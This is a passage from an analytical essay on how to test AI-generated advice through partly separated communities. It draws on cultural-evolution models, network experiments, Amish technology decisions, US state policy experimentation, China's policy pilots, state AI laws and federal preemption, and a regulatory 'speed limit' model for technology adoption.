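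The α = 7 columns also show that skill in the substitute population is still rising. This matters for trials because its members would see modest improvement every generation and have no cause for complaint, even though they had missed out on greater progress. They could discover what they had missed only by looking at a community that had used AI differently.

They would also have to wait long enough before comparing the populations. If the two populations start level, the average substitute user is ahead for the first two generations and behind from the third. Zhong and colleagues found a longer delay in their simulation, where only a tenth of the people used AI at the start. Over 100 runs, median skill was higher at first in the population with substitute users, but the population with complement users overtook it after 18 generations. The two delays aren't comparable, because the simulation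 started differently and used other values of α and β. But in both cases, ending a trial too early would have led to recommending the wrong practice.

### Why substitutes win in a mixed population

In that comparison, each population could adopt only one kind of AI. Zhong and colleagues then put non-users, complement users and substitute users in one population where anyone could learn from anyone.

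They calculated the average skill that each kind of user would reach in every possible mix, and let each kind become more common whenever its average was above the population's. Both kinds of AI user displaced people without AI. Substitute users then displaced complement users until only substitute users remained, whatever the starting mix. Changing the learning parameters affected how quickly this happened but not the outcome.

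This happens because everybody copies the same best person. A complement user who makes a lucky discovery raises the standard for the whole population. Substitute users copy the discovery with smaller errors, so they benefit from variety that other people produce. As substitute users become more common, there are fewer exceptional results to copy, but this slows everyone down equally, so nobody gains by switching back.

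### Three groups with a boundary

The next simulation divided 1,000 people at random into three groups. One group began without AI, one with 10 per cent of its people using it as a complement, and one with 10 per cent using it as a substitute. People learned their skills inside their own group, but could copy how someone in another group used AI.

When two people meet, the chance that the first copies the second's way of using AI is 1/(1 + e^(−δd)), where d is how far ahead the second person is in skill and δ sets how strongly people respond to that gap. The paper's supplement lists δ = 10 for its main comparison. At that value, people copy someone equally skilled half the time, someone 0.1 ahead 73 per cent of the time, and someone 0.5 ahead almost always.

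The boundary is the share of meetings that people reserve for their own group. In the paper's example, this share was 85%, and the other 15% of meetings were with anyone. About a third of those would also be within their own group, so roughly one meeting in ten crossed a boundary. The complement slowly spread through all three groups. Without the boundary, and with nothing else changed, the substitute took over.

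In the version with groups, substitute use spread across the boundaries slowly enough for the complement group to build up its advantage. Once that group was ahead, the same habit of copying successful people favoured the complement, a process called cultural group selection by imitation. A version with ten groups gave the same result.

However, the evidence for the 0.85 figure is weak because it comes from a single run. When the researchers varied the boundary and ran each setting 100 times, the complement spread through the whole population only when the share was above about 0.9. Below that, it sometimes gained ground by chance, but the substitute then displaced it. With three equal groups, a share of 0.9 means that only about one meeting in fifteen crosses a boundary, and few towns with an internet connection are that isolated.

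The numbers for the single run also probably contain a misprint. The paper gives both uses the same 20 per cent cut in error, with cuts in spread of 40 per cent for the complement and 50 per cent for the substitute. With those values, substitute users would do slightly worse than complement users even in the short run, so the boundary would have nothing to hold back. Yet the substitute won in the run without a boundary. The runs that put the threshold near 0.9 are the better guide, because they used cuts in error of 20 and 30 per cent, which do give the substitute a short-run advantage unless the skill is very easy to copy.

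### What separation costs

A boundary also reduces the number of people each person can learn from. The next table shows growth per generation for the hard skill (α = 7, β = 1) in completely separate communities of different sizes.

| Learners in the community | No AI | Complement | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| 333 | −0.61 | 0.47 | −0.31 |
| 100 | −1.82 | −0.68 | −0.91 |
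| 30 | −3.02 | −1.82 | −1.51 |

Splitting 1,000 people into three isolated groups cuts the complement's growth by more than two-thirds, and the other two groups begin to lose the skill. In groups of 100, everyone loses it. The complement lowers the minimum community size needed to keep the skill from 616 people to about 204. The substitute leaves the minimum at 616, because halving both α and β doesn't change their ratio.

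In a community of 30 the substitute is the least bad choice, so a trial in very small communities could favour it for reasons that wouldn't apply to a whole country. (The paper's supplement says that larger populations leave more room for substitutes, but its own inequality implies the opposite.)

The communities need to be separate only in the practice the trial is testing. Two towns can follow different advice about AI in schools while their teachers go to the same conferences and read the same journals. That would keep N large for teaching skills in general. But it would also give teachers many chances to hear how well things are going in the other town, and it isn't obvious that anyone could prevent this while still letting them share teaching skills.

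### How far to trust the model

Zhong and colleagues say that their model lacks strong empirical validation. Researchers have cited Henrich's model more often than they have tested it. The evidence that AI makes people's work more alike comes mostly from one-off experiments and from observing what people currently write, and nobody has measured what happens over many rounds of learning.

The model also assumes one general AI system with a fixed effect. In practice, people compare several systems, some people use them much more skilfully than others, and developers who notice that outputs are too similar can try to make them more varied. People may also go through rounds of faster learning with AI, and could reach a very high level before progress slows. By then, a newer kind of AI might have solved the lack of variety. The model also doesn't distinguish between learning from other people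 and working things out for oneself.

The results also depend heavily on the assumption that AI helps people get closer to the best human, and that anything better than that human comes from variation among the users. But an AI system can find a better method itself, as AlphaGo did. The paper suggests that AI will help people reach the best solution where the goal is well defined, and that heavy use is a long-term risk in open-ended fields such as art and invention. AI systems may eventually make discoveries in open-ended fields too, in which case the substitute's growth rate in the tables is too low, possibly by a lot.

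Despite these doubts, some separation between communities is still needed to reveal a practice's slow harms when its benefits are quick. This general point doesn't depend on the Gumbel distribution or on AI reducing variety. The amount of separation needed does depend on such details, so 0.9 is not a target for policy.

### Experiments on who can see whom

Researchers have found conflicting evidence on whether groups solve problems better when everyone can see everyone else's solutions. David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) simulated people searching for good solutions to a complex problem and copying those who did better. In the long run, a network in which people saw only their immediate neighbours' solutions outperformed a fully connected one. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) tested human participants in eight different networks and found that the networks that spread information faster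 did better.

*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) tested partial separation with people. Participants in groups of six tried to make a remedy for a virus by combining three ingredients at a time. Some combinations produced a new ingredient, which made further combinations possible. Two lines of discovery, A and B, could each lead to a third-level ingredient, and the next step needed both of these ingredients.

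Each person had 72 tries. In the fully connected groups, everyone saw all the other members' remedies after each try. The other groups were split into three pairs, and people saw only their partner's remedies. From the 36th try, individuals occasionally moved between pairs.

Seven of the 12 partly connected groups completed both lines and then combined them. None of the fully connected groups completed both. They did better early on, but they reached their best remedy after 35 tries on average and then got stuck. People adopted a useful new ingredient within two tries of its discovery almost 70 per cent of the time. This moved the whole group along one line, and starting again on the other would have meant accepting worse scores for a while.

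Keeping the pairs separate didn't guarantee variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to follow the same line, so they had nothing to combine when they met. Trial sites could easily have the same problem if they ask the same AI system for advice.

Derex and Boyd think their result differs from Mason and Watts's because the tasks were different. Mason and Watts's participants searched a map on which they could move from any point to any other in one step, so a group stuck in a poor spot could leave it directly. In the remedy task, participants could reach the best solutions only after someone had made the earlier discoveries. Many social practices are like the remedy task. For example, a country can't set up a good system of vocational training in one step if it has no experienced instructors.

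Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) offer another explanation in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*. They simulated 100 people in ten different networks and obtained both results on the same task by changing whom people copied. Slow networks did better when people copied the best performer they could see, while fast networks did better when people copied the most common solution. Mason and Watts's participants seem to have leaned towards copying the majority, since they were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their contacts shared.

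When people copy the best performer, they quickly end up with the same solution, so it helps if information spreads slowly. When they follow the majority, their solutions stay varied for longer, and fast connections then help good ones spread. In these simulations, the best results on complex problems came from people who looked at only three others and copied the most common solution if it was better than their own.

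That last condition is important because people in the simulation always checked that a solution would improve their own score before adopting it, and a town thinking of copying its neighbours' AI advice usually can't check in advance. Trials of AI advice mostly rely on copying whoever did best, and in that case some separation worked better in the simulations.

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, reach the same conclusion with a more realistic task. They ran 16 competitions in which data scientists worked on statistical modelling problems and adopted only solutions that were better than their own. The groups with slower networks consistently found better solutions. *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* reports experiments in which people guessed numbers and saw their neighbours' scores. Groups connected in tightly knit clusters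 did better on problems that needed broad search, while groups with long-range links did better on problems that needed less.

In the model in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), people can copy each other or combine their different skills to find solutions that none of them would have found alone. Groups that only copied often did worse than the same people working independently. When people mostly collaborated, highly connected networks did best, and such groups got the benefits of both by collaborating first and copying later. Something similar might work for trial sites, whose staff could help each other with problems from the start but wait for the results before deciding whose practice to adopt.

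So the experiments support separation only for problems that take many dependent steps, where people copy the best performer and can't easily jump between solutions. Even then, the separation should be partial. The remedy groups succeeded because people eventually moved between pairs, and Derex and Boyd warn that small isolated groups outside the laboratory would forget more and invent less. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) likewise concludes that intermediate levels of fragmentation are best for accumulating culture.

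### The paradox of diversity

In *Paradox of Diversity in the Collective Brain*, Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues describe a drawback of variety that most of these experiments leave out. A society whose members differ in their beliefs, methods and skills has more ideas to combine, but these differences also make it harder for people to communicate, agree on goals and work together. The paper calls this the paradox of diversity.

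A model of a group with M fields of knowledge to cover illustrates the trade-off between specialisation and mutual understanding. Each person has a limited capacity b for learning. People who specialise can reach skill b in one field but may have no knowledge in common. If everyone learns everything, they understand each other well, but each person reaches only skill b/M in any field. A small town needs a general practitioner, while a city as large as New York can support doctors who treat one part of the kidney, as long as other specialists cover the rest.

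The same trade-off affects communities that follow different advice, because the variety that makes the trial informative also makes its results harder to use. Suppose one district adopts an AI-designed way of teaching mathematics and another keeps the old one. After ten years they may use different textbooks, teach topics in a different order and set different exams. It is then hard to tell which district did better, and a teacher from one can't simply take over a class in the other. A common exam would make the results easier to compare if both districts agreed to it at the start, but it would also push them to teach the same things.

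Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also argue that a society does less well than it could at present if it keeps the variety it will need when conditions change. At any given time, some communities will be using worse practices than others, and their residents will be worse off as a result. Residents of a town that holds back from good medical advice could reasonably ask why they should be the ones to preserve variety for everybody else.

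The right amount of contact also depends on scale. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that cities and countries usually have too few connections among their members and gain from more, while small teams can easily have too many. A country might therefore benefit from improving the exchange of results between distant regions while letting people at each trial site work without constant news from the others.

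### How the Amish decide on technology

The Amish have run something like local trials of technology for more than a century. They are Christian communities, mostly in the United States, known for travelling by horse and buggy, but they don't reject all technology. Each church district, usually of 20 to 40 households, keeps its own rules about what members may own and use. Members reaffirm the rules twice a year before communion, and a serious disagreement can delay it. No central authority decides for all Amish, although the bishops of neighbouring districts consult one another.

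Districts have reached different answers. Some allow tractors in the fields, while others allow them only at the barn, to power machinery, and keep horses for fieldwork. Many keep telephones out of the house but let several families share one in a small hut outside, so that people can call a doctor without calls interrupting family life or replacing visits.

Kevin Kelly's *What Technology Wants* (2010) describes how a new device often enters a community. A member who likes gadgets asks the bishop for permission to try one. The bishop may agree, on the understanding that the member will give it up if the community decides it does harm. The neighbours then watch how it affects the member's family and the people around them, sometimes for years.

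This arrangement has much of what a trial of AI advice would need. The first user has agreed in advance to stop, and the neighbours still have the old method and know how to use it. Distinctive dress, a German dialect and marriage within the church slow down copying from the outside world. The communities have also decided what they are trying to protect. They care more about whether a device will weaken families or make neighbours less dependent on one another than about whether it saves work. One district is far too small to sustain complex crafts by itself, but its members trade and work with people from other districts, so the separation applies mainly to the rules.

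The Amish example is much weaker as evidence that local trials pick out good technology. Nobody assigns devices to districts at random or keeps systematic records of the results. The Amish population doubles roughly every 20 years because families are large and most children stay, so its growth doesn't show that the decisions about tractors were right. Districts that stray too far from their neighbours' rules risk losing fellowship with them, so their choices aren't independent. Neighbours can notice that a family has stopped visiting, but they would probably miss a small rise in cancer.

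The Amish also depend on people who made other choices. They use hospitals, roads and markets that the surrounding society built, and they could see how telephones and cars affected other Americans before deciding whether to accept them. A government that hoped to learn from other countries' use of AI would similarly rely on those countries to take the risk.

How people become members also matters. Amish people choose baptism as young adults, knowing the rules. Those who can't accept the rules may leave, though they can face shunning if they leave after baptism. People in an ordinary town haven't agreed to anything like this. If the town council delayed an AI recommendation that the next town was already benefiting from, many residents would use it at home.

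## States and regions as places to test policy

Unlike a church district, a state or province can change its tax code, schools or hospital rules. It also usually has enough people to keep up skills that a small isolated community would lose. If one state follows an AI recommendation on such a matter, others that haven't can watch what happens.

The idea is older than AI. In 1932 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to make and sell ice. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that one brave state could act as a laboratory and try new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Judges have since used the argument to defend state policies on medical marijuana, assisted suicide and guns near schools.

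Brandeis assumed that states would choose to experiment and that other states could use the results. Economists have found reasons to doubt both.

### Waiting for the neighbours

Copying a law takes very little effort. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, mentions a California trade law of 1931 that ten other states copied word for word, including two serious typing errors. A state that expects to copy its neighbour's successes has less reason to run its own trials. Economists call this free-riding. Susan Rose-Ackerman worked out an early version of this argument in 1980. Politicians who run a trial may lose their seats if it fails, while every other state shares the benefit if it works. She concluded that states left to themselves would probably produce little worthwhile innovation.

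Strumpf's model has two regions that each choose between a familiar policy and an untried one. The more alike the regions are, the more each can learn from the other's trial, and the more tempted each is to wait for the other to go first. If the regions are similar enough, a central government that had to choose one policy for both would run more trials than they would on their own, because it would take account of what both could learn. The more regions there are, the less similar they need to be for this to hold.

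The result can change when there is more than one untried policy. Suppose two policies look equally promising and a neighbouring state is already testing one. A state then learns more by testing the other than by repeating its neighbour's trial. Together they test both policies even though neither cares about the other, so free-riding can sometimes promote experiments.

Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, are less hopeful about variety. In their model, local governments all pick whichever experiment looks most promising and so duplicate one another's work. The two results are compatible because the policies Strumpf considers look equally good at the start. Relying on similar AI models would make such duplication more likely.

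### A two-state example

States also choose what kind of policy to test, and Callander and Harstad (2013) argue in *Experimentation in Federal Systems* that states have a reason to choose badly. Suppose two neighbouring states want a better programme for unemployed people. One prefers to fund training, and the other prefers to push people to apply for jobs quickly. Their preferred programmes can be represented as points on a line, some distance apart.

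A trial costs 0.25 and has a one-in-three chance of producing a programme that works. A working programme is worth 1 to any state that adopts it. Each state also loses the square of the distance between the programme it ends up with and the one it prefers.

A state with no neighbour would run the trial, because the expected gain of 0.33 is more than the cost. If an identical neighbour is already running one, the state's own trial helps only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails. That reduces the expected gain to 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.22, which is less than the cost, so the state waits.

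A state gains more from its own success if it dislikes the programme its neighbour is testing and would rather not copy it. Each state can therefore keep the other experimenting by making its own programme less attractive to copy. When their preferred programmes are 0.3 apart, the states end up testing programmes 0.83 apart. Both would do better if they tested programmes only 0.17 apart, because each could then use the other's success.

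Callander and Harstad then add a national government that waits for the results and imposes one programme on both states. If only one programme worked, the government chooses that one; otherwise it chooses either with equal probability. A state that runs no trial now risks having to adopt its neighbour's failed programme. Because most trials in this example fail, this risk makes running a trial more attractive, and the states don't have to choose programmes that differ as much to keep each other running trials.

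The table works this out for two distances between the states' preferred programmes. "Gain" is the average benefit to each state after all costs.

| | Distance between tested programmes (preferences 0.3 apart) | Gain | Distance between tested programmes (preferences 0.4 apart) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for both states | 0.17 | 0.290 | 0.22 | 0.278 |
| Each state chooses for itself | 0.83 | 0.179 | 0.63 | 0.237 |
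| National government imposes one programme afterwards | 0.56 | 0.206 | 0.42 | 0.222 |

Imposing one programme is wasteful in itself, because a state may have to give up its own successful programme for a neighbour's that suits it less. Here, imposing one is better than leaving the states alone only when their preferences are less than about 0.35 apart, and never when trials succeed at least half the time. In a version with more states, leaving them alone is always better once their number reaches one divided by the chance of success. With fifty states, a national rule could improve matters only if each trial had less than a 2 per cent chance of succeeding.

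Callander and Harstad also consider a remedy that leaves states free to differ, in which a state that copies a policy pays the state that developed it. When the two states' preferences are 0.3 apart, a payment of about 0.07 would bring them to the best positions in the table. A federal grant to states whose policies others adopt might have a similar effect, but someone would have to determine which states had copied which.

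The model is very simple, and nobody has measured how often states choose a policy to deter their neighbours from copying it. More generally, a successful trial helps other states only if they could accept the policy. An AI adviser can tailor a recommendation closely to one state's politics, laws and budget, which may be good for that state but makes the result less useful to others.

### Trials run from the centre

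Cai and Treisman point out that central governments often treat regions differently, whereas Strumpf assumes that they have to treat every region alike. A 2003 survey in Britain counted well over 100 local pilot schemes in five years, on matters from smoking to help for single parents looking for work, and raised the worry that the country might run out of untouched places to test. Even the Soviet government allowed regional trials. One in Georgia in the 1970s raised farm output, and its methods later spread.

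Under central control, a candidate for national office can win without carrying every district, so he or she can promise risky trials in districts whose votes aren't needed, hoping to find something useful for the rest. In Cai and Treisman's model, this and the wider benefit of information usually lead central governments to run too many trials, while independent local governments run too few. A government that tested AI advice mainly in opposition districts would fit the model well, and residents there would have good reason to object.

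### What China learned from its trials

China offers the largest body of evidence on centrally directed trials. Its ministries usually test a policy at a few "experimentation points" before deciding whether to extend it nationwide. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, collected 19,812 government documents and identified 633 such trials that began between 1980 and 2020. They compared the places that took part with those that didn't, tracked local budgets and officials' careers, and recorded which policies went national.

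The agency that oversees many of the trials wants representative sites, but in 80.7 per cent of trials the sites were richer on average than other places. Random choice would give about half. The bias was at least as strong for simple policies, which suggests that it does not arise only because complicated policies might need capable local governments.

Career incentives partly explain the bias towards rich places. Local leaders who took part in a successful trial were 22.3 per cent more likely to be promoted, and places whose leaders had most to gain joined more trials. Favouritism also played a part. When someone who had worked in a province became a minister, that ministry gave the province 28.8 per cent more trials. Together, such political motives account for nearly half of the bias.

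Local governments then spent more to support the trials, with each extra trial raising a county's spending on the relevant area by about 5 per cent. Other places didn't make a similar increase when the policy reached them, so the trials had tested the policy together with extra money that the wider rollout lacked.

Wang and Yang also checked whether the central government accounted for such advantages. Chinese counties earn money by converting farmland for building, and some received windfalls because of their terrain and changes in national interest rates. These windfalls had nothing to do with the policies on trial, but policies were significantly more likely to go national when their trial sites received them. After a policy went national, places that resembled the trial sites benefited substantially more than others.

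The trials did screen out some policies, since 46 per cent of them never led to a national policy. Many scholars also think the trials helped China's economic rise, and biased trials may well have been better than none. But some good policies probably failed because their trial sites had bad luck, and some mediocre ones probably succeeded because their sites were rich.

AI advice would create the same temptations. A province chosen to test an AI-designed curriculum might assign its best teachers to it, and the AI developer might send engineers to help. This extra help also makes a hidden fault less likely to show, which lowers q in the earlier calculation. Choosing the sites by lot and fixing their budgets in advance would deal with much of this. Ministers could also require a second round of tests in poorer places before extending the policy to everyone.

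### Whether American states copy what works

American states choose their own policies, so officials have less need to impress a ministry, but they may still copy other states without looking at results. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, traced 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. For each year, they examined which earlier adopters of a policy best predicted which of the remaining states would adopt it next.

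They measured how similar states were in location, in population and economy, in presidential voting, and in which party controlled the state government. For each kind of similarity, they scored how widely a policy had spread among the states most like a given state. The score is about zero if those states adopted the policy as often as chance would predict, and close to one if they adopted it much more often.

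In the 1970s, a state's odds of adopting a policy were about 1.4 times as high when the score for adoption by nearby states was one rather than zero. The figure for states that voted similarly was 1.1, and party control had no consistent effect. By the 2010s, party control had become the best predictor. In states where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers, the odds were about 1.9 times as high when other states under the same party had adopted the policy. The figure was about 1.6 for states that voted similarly and 1.5 for nearby states.

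The expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, shows how this can go wrong. Under the Affordable Care Act, the federal government paid the full cost of covering newly eligible people until 2016 and roughly 90 per cent afterwards. Republican-voting states still tended to join late or stay out, although a larger share of their residents would have benefited. When Medicaid began in 1966, a state's voting didn't predict how soon it joined.

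These patterns don't prove that party loyalty causes the copying, and DellaVigna and Kim didn't know how well most of the policies worked. Among a smaller set that economists had evaluated, party politics came to matter more in the spread of both effective and ineffective policies. Callander and Harstad cite evidence that successes do spread between American states, mainly between similar ones, so states don't seem to ignore results. But a success in a Democratic state probably influences Republican states less than it would have fifty years ago, and vice versa.

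Brandeis's assumption that states will experiment looks safer. States regularly try new policies, and neither wealth nor a large population predicted which states went first. California went first most often, but small Connecticut was also near the top. Policies now spread faster, with the average chance that a remaining state adopts one in a given year rising from 3 to 5 per cent. That leaves less time for slow harms to appear before other states adopt the policy.

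State vaccination laws since 1980 spread without a strong party pattern, whereas COVID measures split along party lines. Whether an AI recommendation became partisan could depend on who announced it, and it might escape party politics if neither party claimed it first.

### Experiments without controls

Even a state that wanted to learn from another's policies would often learn little. *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* (Wiseman and Owen, 2018) describes state policies as a haphazard patchwork that lacks most of what makes an experiment informative. A proper policy experiment varies the policy on purpose, allows for other differences between places, collects the same data everywhere and repeats the test. States that pass different laws for their own reasons need not do any of this. If one state changes its school funding in the same year that its main industry collapses, any difference between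 its results and its neighbour's may reflect the collapse more than the funding change.

Wiseman and Owen find better examples in federal programmes. After dust storms stripped topsoil from American farms, the Department of Agriculture built research stations in distant farming areas to test ways of holding the soil in place. Federal workers then applied the methods around the country, varying them by region. The programme also studied how to persuade farmers to adopt the methods, and its successors have produced hundreds of scientific papers.

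That work has lasted for most of a century, and soil is easier to measure than the effects of a curriculum. Still, the work shows that central coordination is compatible with local variety. States could test different AI recommendations while a federal agency made sure they all measured results the same way.

### Rules about AI and policies from AI

When Americans talk about states as laboratories for AI, they nearly always mean testing laws that regulate it. A state can also test a policy that an AI system recommended, such as a new way to fund schools. A law on AI audits may show whether audits are practical, but not whether the school funding advice was sound.

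States have tried many AI rules. State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's policy director, quoted in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The bills cover chatbots that talk to children, employers' use of AI and the prevention of catastrophes.

There are almost no organised trials of policies recommended by AI. Officials may well ask chatbots about policy, but unless they record which measures began that way, nobody can compare states that took the advice with states that didn't. Utah's trial of AI prescribing comes close, but it tests decisions about patients rather than policy.

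Three states have passed laws regulating "frontier" developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these companies to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

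The three laws have different deadlines and starting dates, and only Illinois requires audits. Comparing the states would still be a poor way to measure the effects of these differences, because the same few companies have to obey all three laws and offer largely the same models everywhere. If an audit for Illinois makes a model safer, the model becomes safer in Texas too, so Illinois can't be compared with a state the audit didn't affect. Catastrophes are also rare, so a few years without one would be weak evidence that the laws had prevented any.

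The states can learn more about how to run such a law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks without waiting for certainty or fixing detailed rules too early. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check their claims. California still has to settle which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and which incident reports need urgent attention. Other governments can use the answers even though there is no control group.

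States haven't waited for those answers. New York passed its law before California's had taken effect, and Illinois legislators built on both within months. All three states have Democratic governors, as the research on party copying might suggest. But the Illinois bill passed almost unanimously, so party loyalty can't be the whole explanation.

Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law before the law took effect, so the state never tested whether it would work. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over the law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the governor signed a milder replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

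### Washington's attempt to stop state rules

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Under the order, states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous could also lose some broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would place few burdens on companies. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation.

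The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replies that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state laws. Its point about the president is strong, since an executive order isn't a statute. A court could still find that a particular state law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. The surest way for the federal government to override state laws is through Congress, which has not yet passed a law to do so.

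Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have come closest to an agreed text. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described their first version in June. It targeted state laws on AI development, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) noted, and leading members of both parties attacked it. Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on developers over risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still protect minors, regulate those who use AI and set terms for their own purchases.

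On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption" instead. Federal law would set a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in force. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the chances of this version, though President Trump would still have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto. Someone would also have to decide which of two laws protects people better. A shorter reporting deadline is clearly stricter than a longer one, but an audit requirement is hard to compare with a right to sue.

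On 22 November, a bipartisan council of the National Governors Association proposed that the federal government handle national and international risks from AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Governors want federal AI rules that leave states room to protect residents*). States would keep the power to protect their residents and to govern how people and organisations use AI within the states' own responsibilities. The council also wants independent safety reviews of advanced models, regular reviews of the rules, and no needless duplication or conflict between federal and state law. Its leaders, two Democrats and two Republicans, urged Congress to be careful about overriding the states.

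### The case for one national rule

The administration argues that differing state rules would slow an industry on which companies are spending trillions of dollars, and would put the country at risk in its race with China. It is hard to say how much state rules slow the industry. But following fifty sets of rules is costly, especially for small companies that can't afford large legal departments.

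State rules for developers also raise a democratic objection. If a company changes a model for everyone because of a California law, people in Ohio are affected by a law they had no vote on. And if a state attracts developers with light regulation and one of their models causes a disaster, the damage won't stop at the state border. In both cases, Brandeis's promise that the rest of the country would run no risk doesn't hold.

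The federal government can also draw on classified information about attacks and foreign models, and can employ specialists whom most states would struggle to hire. Free-riding theory also supports a federal role, because every state benefits from a good safety test but only one has to pay for it.

These are strong arguments for a national rule on how companies develop the most advanced models, but much weaker ones for blocking state rules before a national rule exists. In Callander and Harstad's model, the national government waits for the states to finish their trials before it chooses. A ban on new state rules would reverse that order and leave Congress with less to learn from when it writes the national rule.

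A federal minimum would keep some of the variety among states, but no state would be without rules. States without rules are the natural comparison group, so losing them would be serious for most policies, but it would matter less for AI because the models are used across state borders anyway. A national rule could also provide evidence that the states can't. For example, the federal government might order more frequent audits for some developers, chosen at random, and compare what the auditors found.

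The arguments for uniformity mostly do not apply to how a state uses AI advice. Oregon can try an AI-designed reading programme without changing anything in Florida's schools, and no developer has to build a different model for it. The savings clauses in the FRONTIER Act and the governors' principles both leave this area largely to the states.

A state could run a trial on its own by drawing lots among its counties and letting half of them follow a recommendation while the rest kept the existing policy. The counties would share state laws and official statistics, which removes much of the confusion in comparisons between states. The main obstacle would be money, because the state would pay for a result that the other forty-nine could use for free. A federal grant could cover the cost, on condition that the state fixed its measures of success in advance and published the results even if the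 advice proved bad.

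## Staged rollout and limits on the speed of adoption

A state that draws lots among its counties could start by letting a few follow an AI recommendation, instead of half of them at once, and look at their results before deciding whether to let in more. This is called staged rollout. Companies often expand in a similar way, as Waymo has with its driverless cars.

A delay and a permanent cap both differ from a staged rollout. A delay holds the recommendation back from everyone, so nobody has results to look at when it ends. A cap that lets no more than a tenth of schools ever use an AI-designed curriculum limits the damage from a bad curriculum but denies a good one to the other schools. Governments also run pilots that change nothing, because ministers have already decided on the wider rollout or have no plans for one. Such pilots are easy to recognise by asking, before they start, what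 result would stop the next step.

### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

People learn about the effects of a new practice in two ways. Learning by doing means learning from increased use. If ten thousand people try an AI-designed diet, doctors may notice a rare allergy that they would probably miss among ten. Learning by waiting means learning as time passes while the level of use stays the same. If the same ten thousand people stay on the diet for twenty years, doctors can also see how it affects their hearts.

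Adding users can't substitute for years of use, and neither can adding trial sites. Two million people who follow the diet for a month eat as many meals as ten thousand people do in almost 17 years, but none of them has been on it for more than a month.

Waiting also has limits. If nobody is on the diet, researchers will learn little about its effect on the heart in twenty years of waiting, although laboratory work may give some clues. Some harms appear only with both many users and time. For example, a new kind of loan might cause trouble only when most banks offer it and the economy then turns down.

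Learning by doing exposes more people to a practice before anyone knows whether it is safe, while learning by waiting delays the benefits if it is safe.

### A speed limit for new technology

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both ways of learning in one model. In each period, a firm decides how far to raise the level of a technology it controls. It can hold the level steady but never lower it. The level can stand for the number of users or for how far the firm has developed the technology, so the model is also relevant to proposals to slow AI development.

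Information accumulates as the level of adoption rises and as time passes, and the two together may reveal something that neither would alone. The firm always knows everything the regulator knows, and possibly more.

The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and a higher level means a larger gain or a larger loss. If society's payoff is v, the firm's is g(v), where g is a curve that bends upwards. Suppose the technology is equally likely to bring society a gain of 10 or a loss of 10. If the firm counts gains double and losses once, its expected payoff is 5, while society's is 0. The firm might weigh gains more heavily because it captures an outsized share of them, or because other people bear much of the harm. The regulator doesn't know how far the firm's interests differ from society's, or what else the firm has learned.

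A regulator in this position could tax the technology, charge for each increase or ban it. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out the level it would choose, given what it knows, if it ran the technology itself. The firm can go up to that level for free, but no further. The regulator adjusts the cap as it learns more.

The first theorem is that no other rule gives society a better guarantee in the worst case, whatever the firm knows and however far its interests differ from society's, within the limits of the model. Part of the argument is that the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. In that case, society can't do better than if the regulator ran the technology itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that.

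Second, the cap never does worse than this. The firm can depart from the regulator's plan only by going more slowly. Since it is keener on the technology than society is, it will hold back only if it has learned something discouraging or expects to learn something important by waiting. If waiting is worthwhile for such a firm, it is also worthwhile for society.

A tax doesn't offer the same protection. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), describes a danger it calls weak optimism. If a technology's harms come as rare disasters, each year without one makes the firm a little more optimistic, perhaps just enough to pay the tax and continue when a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. Adoption keeps rising, and without a hard cap there is no limit to the eventual loss.

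The second theorem shows that when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule among those that give the best guarantee. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where switching to another rule would do at least as well whatever the firm knows and wants, and better in some cases. Time consistency matters because a firm that expects the regulator to give up a rule may stop early, or push ahead, to influence what replaces it.

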